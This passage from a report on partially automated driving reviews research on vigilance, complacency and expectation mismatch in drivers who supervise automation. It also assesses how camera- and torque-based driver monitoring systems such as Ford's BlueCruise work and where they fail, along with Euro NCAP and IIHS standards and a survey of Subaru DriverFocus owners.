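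A follow-up, *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, tested whether people overlook only minor hazards. Viewers were more likely to report a clip the more dangerous it was, but at every level of danger they reported fewer hazards when hazards were rare. This time the effect remained without feedback, though it was much smaller. There is also some evidence from a task closer to driving. In *Safety in numbers*, Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014) had people drive a simulator and report every bus and motorcycle. Drivers were slower to spot whichever was uncommon.

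### Watching a machine that watches

In all these experiments, people looked for the signals themselves, whereas a driver supervising a car has a machine that usually deals with them first. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how such automation affects the person supervising it.

Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep the aircraft on track by hand and manage its fuel. An automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

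After about 20 minutes, people whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout detected far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The constant group included people with the less reliable automation, so consistency seems to have made people stop checking at least as much as quality did. In other experiments, quality also mattered: people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they monitored by hand. Varying the reliability is hardly a usable remedy in a car, since no manufacturer could periodically make its software worse to keep drivers alert.

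Parasuraman and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the monitoring task alone. People now detected failures very efficiently, and the reliability of the automation made no difference.

The opportunity-cost model of attention offers a likely explanation. Each look at the system display took time away from the tracking and fuel tasks, which gave participants a reason to check it less often. A person with only the display to watch has no such reason. If each malfunction stays visible for ten seconds, someone who checks every ten seconds catches all of them, while someone who checks every 30 seconds catches a third.

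This result is more encouraging for partial automation than the clock test. A driver who follows the manual has only one task, and people in this experiment performed well with only one. People did badly on the clock test, which was also a single task, but its signals were brief and faint. However, partial automation frees the driver's attention, and sometimes both hands, for the phone. If the explanation is right, a monitoring system that keeps drivers from taking on a second task removes much of the temptation to stop checking.

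People can also miss more because they have no part in the decisions, not only because they are busy. In one experiment, eighteen professional air traffic controllers worked through a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots choose their own routes and controllers monitor aircraft instead of directing them. The experiment compared active control with passive monitoring in moderate and heavy traffic. Controllers were worse at detecting aircraft on conflicting courses when traffic was heavy, and also when they only monitored. Monitoring had this effect even though they were professionals doing a version of their own job and had not become complacent from using reliable automation.

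*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that experts as well as novices become complacent and that simple practice does not cure it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from a machine or fail to act because it gave no alert, as when a driver doesn't brake for a stopped car because no alarm has sounded. Training, instructions and working in a team did not prevent automation bias in the studies reviewed. So a company cannot make its safety operators reliable just by hiring people with long experience. Experiments on training have examined whether practice at catching actual failures works better than simple practice.

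### Higher degrees of automation

Automation also differs in how much of the work it takes over: a system may point out a problem, recommend a response, or carry out the response itself. Psychologists call the expected result the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder: the more the machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea and the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Linda Onnasch and others had used to support it.

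The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each experiment from less to more automated and correlated that ranking with people's performance. The correlation could range from −1, if performance worsened with every step up in automation, to +1, if it improved with every step. The average was +.51 while the automation worked. When the automation failed and people had to take over, the average across nine experiments was −.34. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased.

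The pattern looked much stronger where automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions. Among six experiments that crossed this line, the correlation with performance after a failure was −.90, but only two of the six had measured that performance, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks. Partially automated cars go well beyond analyzing information, since they choose when to brake and then do it.

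Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four gave little support to the theory. In one, with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation did not affect any of the measures. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the results might hold for simple tasks that students learn in a few hours but saw no basis for applying them to complex work.

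*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a later test of the theory on licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, and their handling of failures did not get worse.

In reply, Wickens and colleagues argued that the study had tested a failure in the plant rather than in the automation. The automation helped crews carry out procedures, and it kept working while a valve stuck open, so it would be unsurprising if it helped them cope with the fault. They added that the study had few crews and no measure of routine performance, and that the operators had reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) answered these criticisms and maintained the skeptical conclusion.

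The objection about the valve matters most for cars, because a silent failure is a failure of the automation itself. The nuclear experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether drivers will notice one. It does give a reason not to assume that the 2014 averages apply to trained people doing familiar work, which includes most driving. Wickens and colleagues call that question open. In lecture slides for NASA, Wickens also says that a system can reduce the harm from its failures by showing people what it is doing.

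### What carries over to driving

A stopped car is much easier to see than a double jump of a clock hand. It is large, stays in view for several seconds and looks larger as the driver approaches. The evidence on strong, long-lasting signals suggests that drivers should miss stopped cars far less often than Mackworth's observers missed jumps. The advantage is smaller when the driver has to notice that something has not happened, such as the car not beginning to slow, and it disappears when the car swerves without warning.

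However, automation errors are far rarer on the road than in these experiments. Mackworth's observers had about 24 signals an hour. A driver whose car needs help once every 1,000 miles has to respond about once every 17 hours at 60 mph, which is 400 times less often. A laboratory session can't reproduce that rate, because volunteers would have to stay for weeks to provide a handful of observations. The experiments show that people miss a larger share of signals as they become rarer, but the rate on the road is too far below the rates tested to estimate how many errors drivers would miss.

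Real danger did not keep the radar observers from missing targets, and the low-prevalence effect persists among medical specialists whose mistakes can be fatal. The mammogram readers mentioned earlier did not get worse over time, which suggests that caring about the result may protect people better against the effects of a long session than against the effects of rare targets. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite older experiments in which changing the rewards for right and wrong answers shifted people's criterion less than changing how often targets appeared.

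They also warn that watching clips is much more passive than driving, so their results may exaggerate what happens to someone at the wheel. This is a good reason for caution about ordinary drivers, but it applies less to someone whose car steers and brakes for them, because their situation is closer to watching clips. Experiments with partially automated cars have not settled how much drivers disengage. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the literature as mixed, with only some studies finding a marked increase in glances away from the road.

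Many car trips are too short for the vigilance decrement to develop as fully as it does in laboratory sessions. A driver who supervises for 15 minutes avoids part of it, and one who takes a break on a long drive can probably recover from it. Complacency is less likely to reset between trips. In several vigilance experiments, people who first practiced with rare signals later did worse than people who had practiced with frequent ones, even when both groups then faced the same signal rate. A driver whose car has gone months without a serious mistake starts even a short trip having practiced with rare signals.

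## Simulator and test-track experiments with automated driving

In a driving simulator or on a closed track, researchers can let an automated car fail without hurting anyone. Some experiments measure whether drivers notice a danger that the car has missed, and others measure whether drivers who are looking at the danger respond to it. Many drivers look at the danger and still do not act in time, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on eye tracking.

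### Spotting hazards from a simulated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the decline in vigilance that Mackworth found also occurs in automated driving. Participants sat at the wheel of a simulated vehicle that drove itself for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. As the drive went on, the share of hazards they detected fell steeply, and they took longer to respond to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and distressing.

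Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up with 60 licensed drivers, who took part for course credit and were just under 20 years old on average. The simulated car held 60 mph along a straight rural road in fog, passing other cars waiting at intersections. About one in 19 of these had stopped with its nose 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and the driver had to press a button on seeing it. Each waiting car was visible for a third of a second and vanished while still 44 metres away, a distance at which 38 centimetres looks about as wide as the full moon.

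Half the drivers passed a waiting car every two seconds and half every four. For some, the cars alternated between left and right, while for others the side was unpredictable. Drivers detected fewer dangerous cars when they passed cars more often and when they couldn't predict the side. Detection fell between the first ten minutes and the second, with no measurable fall after that. From the first ten minutes to the last, it fell by 20% in the most demanding version and 6% in the least demanding, though the difference between these declines could be due to chance.

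False alarms also became rarer, so drivers had become less ready to judge a car dangerous. The practice drive may have contributed to this, because one in ten waiting cars was dangerous there and drivers may have started out expecting more hazards. But this shift cannot explain why drivers also became less able to tell dangerous cars from safe ones.

Greenlee and colleagues concluded that overload, rather than boredom, probably causes the decline. If boredom were the cause, drivers should have stayed more alert when cars appeared more often, but they detected less. Drivers also rated the mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration well above the midpoint of the scale, and were more distressed after the drive than before it. Watching the road for an automated car can therefore be hard work even for someone who never touches the controls.

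This evidence for overload is weaker for quiet highways, because a driver making 15 or 30 fine visual judgements a minute is hardly passive. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, a simulator study at the Technical University of Munich, investigated whether monotony and passive monitoring also reduce vigilance during a partially automated highway drive. Overload could be the problem on some roads and monotony on others. If so, a system that gave every drowsy-looking driver more to do would help some of them and make others worse.

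Drivers also get tired when they steer for themselves, so Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) compared automated and manual driving over 40 minutes in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. Overall hazard detection did not differ significantly between the two groups, but drivers in the automated car got worse faster. They raised more false alarms as the drive went on and became less able to tell hazards from harmless events. Automation may therefore reduce detection only slightly on a short trip.

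These experiments still resemble the clock test more than everyday driving. Even in the slower version of the follow-up, drivers met 48 dangerous cars an hour, and they responded by pressing a button. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks researchers had used to study vigilance in driving. They concluded that what vigilance consists of on real roads remained an open question.

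### Volvo's test-track experiments

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied 106 Volvo Cars employees who were not test drivers and did not work on automated driving. Each supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes as it followed another car around a rural test track at up to 70 km/h. The XC90 steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved to reveal an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

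The researchers briefly told the first 30 drivers that the car was designed to drive itself the whole way, but that they should supervise it and could override it at any time. The drivers got no reminders to watch the road. Eleven of the 30 looked away for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one stared at the center of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the inflatable car appeared. The XC90 braked by itself for this group, and only one driver began steering before it braked.

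The other 76 drivers had to avoid a crash themselves, because the XC90 neither braked nor warned them. Sixteen of them had read a two-page manual explaining the car's limitations and the driver's responsibility. The remaining 60 had taken a half-hour lesson, usually in a classroom some days earlier. They were told that the car did not detect objects on the road, and a video showed them how to steer back when it left its lane.

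All 76 drivers also got attention reminders. A researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered a message on the instrument panel according to fixed rules, for instance after a single 3.4-second glance away. Drivers who ignored the messages got more insistent ones. Half of those who had taken the lesson also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and another message appeared if they let go for more than five seconds.

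| Preparation | Reminders | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Lesson | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Lesson | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Lesson | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Lesson | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 (33%) |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object, and the groups did not differ significantly. The drivers had enough time to avoid it. The object came into view over a crest more than ten seconds ahead, disappeared behind the leading car, and reappeared when that car swerved, about 60 metres and three seconds away. At 70 km/h a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in 27 metres, so a driver had about 1.7 seconds to start braking. Most of those who avoided the object steered around it.

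The drivers who crashed were looking at the road at the end. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of all 76 drivers and found that all but one watched the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel.

### Expectation mismatch

Victor and colleagues call the cause an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the object but wrongly predicts that the car will deal with it. One driver who hit the garbage bag had been about to steer but held back, believing the car would go around it. Drivers later rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation on a seven-point scale. The average was 6.2 among those who crashed and 3.8 among the others.

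Pipkorn and colleagues found further support in the timing of drivers' reactions. They split the drivers into 46 who reported high trust and 26 who reported low trust, leaving out four whose trust fell in between. Both groups first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, a few seconds after it came into view over the crest. But low-trust drivers began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group. High-trust drivers seem to have spent the extra 0.8 seconds waiting for the car to act.

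However, drivers gave these ratings after the event, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag has a reason to say they trusted the car. The link between trust and crashing is therefore only a correlation. Some drivers may also have treated the object as part of a test. Two of the five drivers in the manual group who crashed said they had decided not to intervene, and some pointed out that hitting the object probably would not have been dangerous.

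Expectation mismatch differs from cognitive disengagement. A disengaged driver fails to notice the object because their mind is elsewhere, but a driver with a false expectation may be fully focused on it. Even a camera that could detect daydreaming would not flag such a driver.

The limit this places on gaze monitoring can be written as a formula. Let *a* be the share of dangerous situations in which the driver is looking away, *m*ₐ the miss rate in those situations, and *m*ᵣ the miss rate when the driver is looking at the road. The overall miss rate is

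*m* = *a* × *m*ₐ + (1 − *a*) × *m*ᵣ.

A perfect gaze monitor would reduce *a* to zero, leaving *m* = *m*ᵣ. Suppose that drivers look away in 20% of dangerous situations and miss all of those, and that they miss 28% of the rest, as on Volvo's track. The overall miss rate is then about 42%. The perfect monitor would cut it to 28%, removing a third of the misses, but that is still far above the 2% allowed in the earlier illustration. Reducing it further requires changing what drivers expect of the car.

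Gaze was still somewhat useful as a predictor, though. Among the drivers who had taken the lesson, 38% of those who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Tivesten and colleagues later analyzed the preceding half hour and linked three habits to crashing: seldom looking at the road ahead, staring at it too fixedly, and responding slowly to attention reminders. Of the drivers who crashed, 70% seldom looked at the road ahead. A monitor that tracked a driver's habits for the whole trip might therefore identify some of the people who trust the car too much, even though it could not identify them from their gaze at the critical moment. The researchers found these patterns after they knew who had crashed, so the patterns still need testing on new drivers.

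### Seeing hazards as early but acting later

A simulator study at the University of Leeds found a similar gap between looking and acting. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a town at 30 mph, by day and by night, both manually and with a hands-off Level 2 system. Pedestrians walked toward the road and oncoming cars signalled a turn across the driver's path. Half of them then crossed and half stopped. The researchers had told the drivers that the system could not detect any hazards.

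Drivers first looked at the hazards that crossed their path equally early with and without automation. But with automation, they began to brake or steer about one second later for an oncoming car or a pedestrian from the left, and 0.6 seconds later for a pedestrian from the right. At 30 mph, a car covers 13 metres in a second. Drivers typically responded to the pedestrian from the left before the pedestrian stepped out when driving manually, but afterwards when using automation.

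Overtrust is a less obvious explanation here than on Volvo's track, because the drivers knew the system would not respond to hazards and met a new one about every minute. Lee and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have expected it to respond anyway, or that they needed time to return their hands to the wheel. The instructions may also have discouraged braking, since drivers had to keep the automation on as much as possible and braking switched it off. Real drivers have a similar but weaker incentive, because they turned the system on to avoid driving.

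Other work suggests that automation can also slow recognition. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a simulator experiment in which people recognised hazards more slowly in an automated car than when driving. They also overestimated their awareness of the situation and their readiness to respond. If drivers cannot tell that they are unready, asking them to switch the system off when their attention slips will not help much.

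### Attention reminders and their timing

Drivers in Volvo's experiment watched the road more when they received reminders. None of the 16 who received reminders and had read the manual looked away for more than eight seconds, compared with 11 of the 30 who received no reminders. Between 10 and 15 seconds before encountering the object, drivers with reminders spent 93% of the time looking ahead, compared with 76% for those without. The drivers with reminders had also received fuller instructions, so the reminders may not explain the whole difference.

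The experiments cannot show how many crashes the reminders prevented, because the XC90 braked by itself for every driver who did not get reminders. Without that braking, the sleeping driver would surely have hit the object, though reminders might have kept that person awake. The 28% crash rate is for drivers who got reminders, and the rate without reminders could be a good deal higher.

On Volvo's track, a reminder appeared after a driver had looked away for 3.4 seconds. At 70 km/h a car travels 66 metres in that time, slightly more than the distance to the object when it reappeared. A driver who looked away just as the leading car swerved would therefore have reached the object before the reminder appeared. Such reminders can work only by changing drivers' habits beforehand, so that they look away less often and for less time. Victor and colleagues thought that a shorter threshold would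 probably improve drivers' glances further, but warned that drivers might not accept it. In response to complaints and comments, they had already relaxed one rule for the 60 drivers who took the lesson, so that the first message for looking mostly away from the road came after 17 seconds instead of 12.

Warnings about the road work differently from reminders about the driver. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, an experiment with hands-on Level 2 driving, varied the timing between a directional sound and what the driver sees. Its premise is that a warning may need to guide the driver's attention to a particular place, not just signal danger. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that an earlier prompt would make drivers respond earlier, even those who trust the car. But the car can warn only of hazards it has detected, so better-timed warnings reduce the number of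 silent failures without helping drivers in those that remain.

### Hands on the wheel and shared steering

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help them avoid the object. Nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had taken the same lesson but were free to let go. The drivers who had to hold the wheel also did not begin steering earlier. But the groups were so small that the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 16 percentage points in the crash rate to an increase of about 29.

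The results differ when the steering itself fails. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) compared hands-on and hands-off drivers in a silent failure that let the car drift out of its lane. Hands-on drivers first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and hands-off drivers after 8.5 seconds. Every hands-on driver acted before the car crossed the lane boundary. In an earlier experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, drivers also caught a silent lane drift more often if the car made them hold the wheel after they had ignored visual reminders.

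The likely reason is that holding the wheel saves time and may let the driver correct a sudden swerve by reflex, but gives no information about an object the car is about to hit. A rule that drivers must hold the wheel therefore protects against silent failures that make the car swerve, but perhaps not against those in which it fails to avoid an object. Drivers don't seem to need such a rule to keep their eyes on the road. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* (2024) cites German research, including simulator studies and field tests, in which hands-off driving did not impair visual attention.

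Holding the wheel is also different from sharing the steering, where the driver and the car both turn the wheel all the time. Lee and colleagues point out that people who steer use their eyes to guide their hands, and that automatic steering breaks this link. They describe an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people whose car steered for them looked further ahead than people driving by hand, but swerved more widely around an obstacle after taking over and came closer to hitting it. Victor and colleagues suggested shared control as one of several possible ways to make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge, but they did not test it. Owners' reports give some idea of how people respond to shared control in daily use.

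### Showing what the car has seen

A display could correct the false expectation by letting drivers see that the car has missed something. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this on 48 drivers in a simulator, using graphics that seemed to float over the road. One display drew a colored box around each object the car had detected, another drew the car's planned path, and a third combined them. A comparison group had no display. During a silent failure, no alarm sounded, but the displays showed the hazard without a box or the planned path running through it.

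The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and the planned path increased their trust the most. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness, which favors the boxes. More trust is a doubtful benefit for a supervisor, since all the drivers who crashed on Volvo's track trusted the car. Only about six people tested each combination of display and lighting. Having to notice that a box is missing also gives drivers another vigilance task, which may get harder after months in which every box has appeared.

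### Signs of readiness in the body

A driver may watch the road without being ready to act, so researchers have looked for better signs of readiness in the brain, heart and skin. Wang and colleagues recorded their drivers' brain waves and muscle activity and identified a possible neural correlate of situation awareness during silent failures. *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* (2026) applies this approach on real roads. It uses wearable sensors in Level 2 cars and fits the classification to each driver because people differ so much.

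Most other recent work concerns Level 3 takeover requests. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 people took over a simulated car after a spoken request, prompted by either a pedestrian in the road or a crashed vehicle. Before the request, they had been doing nothing, talking, or working on a memory task. The type of hazard had the largest effect, with the pedestrian requiring longer and less consistent maneuvers. The tasks had smaller effects on how people handled the car, and heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity varied less consistently with the tasks.

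That makes it doubtful whether a car could judge a driver's readiness from such signals alone. The equipment was also fragile, even in a laboratory, and the researchers had to discard nine people's brain recordings. The experiment provides little evidence about silent failures, because a voice told the drivers to take over. Timing began only when they first moved the pedals or wheel, so it excluded the time a supervisor would need to notice a problem.

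The same caution applies to findings about where drivers look. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. People kept their eyes mainly on the road when driving by hand, but when the car drove, they spent long periods looking at a tablet that showed what the car was doing. Level 3 permits this, but it would be a lapse at Level 2. The time drivers have to respond also differs. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), another Level 3 experiment, drivers had eight seconds to regain control after a picture and a voice alerted them. Volvo's drivers got no alert and had three seconds from the moment the object reappeared.

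### From one staged failure to a miss rate

Volvo's 28% should not go straight into the formula for crashes per mile. With 76 drivers, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 19% to 39%. The figure also covers only one kind of emergency, which the researchers designed to be difficult.

The setting could have made drivers either less or more likely to intervene than they would be on the road. Drivers on a closed track or in a simulator don't expect to be killed, and some may have let the car continue for that reason. But researchers sat in the car with them, nobody was using a phone, and the drive lasted only half an hour. An owner alone on a familiar road, after months without the system making a mistake, may be less attentive. Pipkorn and colleagues note that a more realistic test would be hard to justify because it would put people at risk of a real crash.

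Most drivers also faced only one failure that called for them to act, so the 28% is a miss rate for first failures. The average over repeated failures would be lower if a fright makes people more careful. For example, a driver who missed 28% of first errors but only 2% of the next nine would miss 4.6% overall. The group that had read the manual provides a small test of this, because their car had drifted slowly into the next lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared. Six of the 16 let it drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag, about the same proportion as among drivers whose car had made no earlier mistake. Their trust may have recovered in those 15 minutes. Or, as Koopman's account of selective trust would suggest, they may have learned to doubt the car's steering but not its handling of obstacles.

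## How driver monitoring works and what tests show it detects

On Volvo's test track, a researcher in the back seat judged whether the driver was watching the road. In a production car, software has to infer this from sensors that measure physical signs such as force on the steering wheel, head angle or eyelid position. In tests, the better systems detect a driver who looks down for several seconds. They are worse at detecting one who keeps glancing up or holds a phone in line with the road, and they cannot directly measure what a driver is thinking about.

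### Sensing hands on the wheel

The oldest method measures torque, the twisting force a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. A hand resting on the wheel without turning it may produce too little torque to register, while a weight on one side of the rim produces torque with nobody holding on. Some cars instead have a touch sensor in the rim that detects the electrical effect of a hand. Neither method detects whether the driver is watching the road.

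Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-required mode for roads where the company does not allow hands-free driving. According to the NTSB, the first warning in that mode comes after 15 seconds without steering input, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 470 metres. A camera also tracks the driver's gaze in both the hands-required and hands-free modes. The NTSB considers steering torque alone a poor measure of engagement, and in 2020 it repeated a recommendation that six manufacturers develop something better. It rates five of the manufacturers' responses acceptable and one unacceptable.

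### From a camera image to a gaze zone

A monitoring camera usually works with an infrared lamp, which lights the driver's face at night without dazzling anyone, because people can't see infrared. Software finds the face in each image and locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, the eyelids and the nose. The spacing of these points changes predictably as the head turns, so the software can use it to calculate the head's angle.

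The software then estimates how far the eyes have turned within the head, typically by comparing the position of the pupil's center with that of the lamp's reflection on the surface of the eye. It combines this angle with the head angle to get the direction of gaze. A driver whose head tilts 10 degrees down and whose eyes turn down another 15 degrees is looking 25 degrees below straight ahead. If dark glasses hide the eyes, the software can use only the head angle and may estimate the gaze at 10 degrees down.

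Next, the software works out which part of the cabin the line of gaze passes through. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, Ford divided the driver's surroundings into zones, including the windshield, the instrument panel, the upper and lower parts of the center screen, the front side windows and the footwells. The software classes drivers as attentive only when they are looking through the windshield. It therefore classes a driver who checks the side window before changing lanes as inattentive, and the driver avoids a warning only because the glance is brief.

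The NTSB gives the maximum error of Ford's gaze tracking as 4.1 degrees. That is 2.6 inches at the bottom edge of the windshield, 36 inches from the driver's eyes, and about 7 metres, or two lane widths, at 100 metres down the road. The camera can usually distinguish the windshield from the center screen, but it can't determine whether the driver is looking at a stopped car ahead or at a truck two lanes away.

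### How BlueCruise warns the driver

A timer starts when the driver's gaze leaves the windshield. In the Mach-E, the first alert comes after five seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel then, the alert is only a message on the panel, and a chime follows three seconds later if the driver still hasn't looked up. A driver looking anywhere else gets the message and the chime together.

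If the driver doesn't respond to the first two warnings, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, such as a vibration. As a last resort, it brakes, slowing to about 6 mph if it detects the lane lines and no vehicle ahead, or stopping completely if it can't detect the lines. Some manufacturers also lock out drivers who ignore the warnings, so they can't turn the automation back on until they have parked and restarted the car.

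The timer in Ford's version resets too easily. The NTSB found that a forward glance of 0.2 seconds is normally enough to reset it. A driver could look away for five seconds, glance ahead for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without ever getting a warning.

Drivers can't take in much of a traffic scene in a very brief glance. In the San Antonio crash, the driver was looking back and forth between the center screen and the road. The NTSB concluded that his glances at the road, which lasted up to 0.4 seconds, were too short for him to recognize the stopped car as a hazard.

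### The phone in front of the windshield

In the other crash the NTSB investigated, in Philadelphia, the driver appeared to be looking through the windshield, but an image from the car showed a rectangular object in her hand. Investigators wanted to know whether a driver could read a phone without setting off the timer. In November 2024 they put a driver of similar height in a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan. They matched the seating position, steering column and camera view to the image from the crash.

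Ford made the monitoring system behave as though BlueCruise were on and connected a screen that showed the system's output live. The driver looked in turn at several markers, including two just inside the bottom edge of the windshield zone and two just below it. When he was holding a phone, which was six inches long and three inches wide, he looked at that too. Investigators recorded which zone the software assigned to each glance.

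| Where the driver looked | No phone | Phone held upright | Phone held sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Windshield | Windshield |
| Two markers just inside the windshield zone | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Right marker below the windshield | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Left marker below the windshield | Instruments | Instruments | Alternated between the two |

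The system located the driver's gaze correctly at almost every marker, even near the edge of a zone. It made errors when he looked at a phone held above the wheel, because the phone was in the same direction as the road. The camera is on the steering column and faces the driver, so it also can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

Software could in principle tell a near object from a far one by how much the eyes turn toward each other, but when someone reads a phone half a metre away, each eye turns inward by only about 3.6 degrees, which is less than the maximum tracking error. A camera that could see the driver's hands would be more likely to detect the phone.

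The test used one driver in one parked car, and he was three inches taller than the driver in the crash. It doesn't measure how often drivers use phones this way or how often the system misses them. It does show that the system can register a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road, even when its gaze tracking is working well.

### How long a driver may look away

Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating program, sets stricter limits on looking away than Ford did in 2022. As the NTSB describes the rules, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or whose shorter glances away total ten seconds within any 30-second period. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. These are conditions for a top rating, so a manufacturer may still sell a car that does not meet them.

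In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, rates driver monitoring in partially automated cars. Its test procedure, *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), gives the car up to ten seconds to warn the driver in two ways, such as a sound and a message.

| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP | IIHS, for a good mark |
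|---|---|---|---|
| Warning after one long look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Distance covered at 70 mph | 156 metres | 94 metres | 313 metres |
| Short glances that add up | Not counted | 10 seconds in any 30 | Not tested |
| Forward look needed to reset the timer | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds | Not tested |

The Mach-E's five-second limit therefore fails one program's standard but easily meets the other's. The driver in the IIHS test also looks down continuously, so the test would not have revealed the weakness in Ford's timer.

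Even Euro NCAP's limits allow a good deal of inattention. If looking at the road for two seconds resets both the timer for long glances and the running total of time spent looking away, a driver could repeatedly look away for just under three seconds and back for two. That driver would be looking away almost 60% of the time without a warning. If the total did not reset, the limit of ten seconds in 30 would cap that share at about a third.

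None of these limits is short enough to guarantee a timely warning. In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 70 mph when its driver can first make out a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car needs 70 metres to brake to a stop. If the driver looks away just as the vehicle comes into view, a five-second warning comes after the collision. A three-second warning comes with 56 metres left, and a driver who then takes a second to start braking hits the vehicle at about 56 mph. To prevent the crash, the warning would have to come within about 1.5 seconds.

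As with the reminders on Volvo's track, most of the benefit has to come from changing drivers' habits. A limit on total time spent looking away suits this better than a limit on the length of a single glance, because it covers a driver's behavior over half a minute. It would also have applied in San Antonio, where the NTSB calculated that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

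### False alarms and annoyance

A 1.5-second limit on glances away from the road would set off warnings for much of what careful drivers do. Suppose a driver looks away 300 times an hour for an average of one second, and the share of glances lasting longer than *t* seconds is exp(−*t*). A five-second limit would produce about two warnings an hour, a three-second limit 15, and a 1.5-second limit 67. Real glances don't follow this curve exactly, but warnings will rise steeply as the limit approaches the length of an ordinary look at a mirror or the speedometer.

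Subaru's DriverFocus camera can also monitor people during ordinary driving. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners. Among those who used the system at least occasionally, 97% had received a distraction warning in the previous 30 days and 28% had received ten or more. Of those who had received a warning, 43% said that most or all of their warnings came when they were not distracted.

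Many of these warnings were probably justified. Owners described what they had been doing when they received a warning they considered unjustified, and 37% mentioned adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, which takes the eyes off the road. The most common answer was changing lanes, at 52%. Subaru suppresses distraction warnings while the turn signal is on, so Cox and colleagues suspect that many of these drivers had not signaled.

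Other warnings look like errors. Among drivers who received warnings but said they were rarely or never looking away, 31% had been shifting in their seats and 13% had been touching their face or head. Sunglasses, low sun and an arm in front of the camera caused trouble for a few drivers. Fewer than half of all owners agreed that the system worked well in all weather and light.

Although 44% of owners found the alerts annoying, 87% drove with the system on every time or most times, and 70% wanted it in their next car. Only 4% of those with a driver profile had switched the system off in their profile, most often because it gave too many alerts or annoyed them. Cox and colleagues point out that people who get many warnings are probably the ones who would benefit most.

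The sample probably makes drivers look more tolerant than they are. Only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and 69% of those who did were over 60, an age group that drives distracted less often. The survey also relied on drivers' own accounts instead of observing their behavior: 19% of users believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash, and 43% said they looked away from the road less with the system on.

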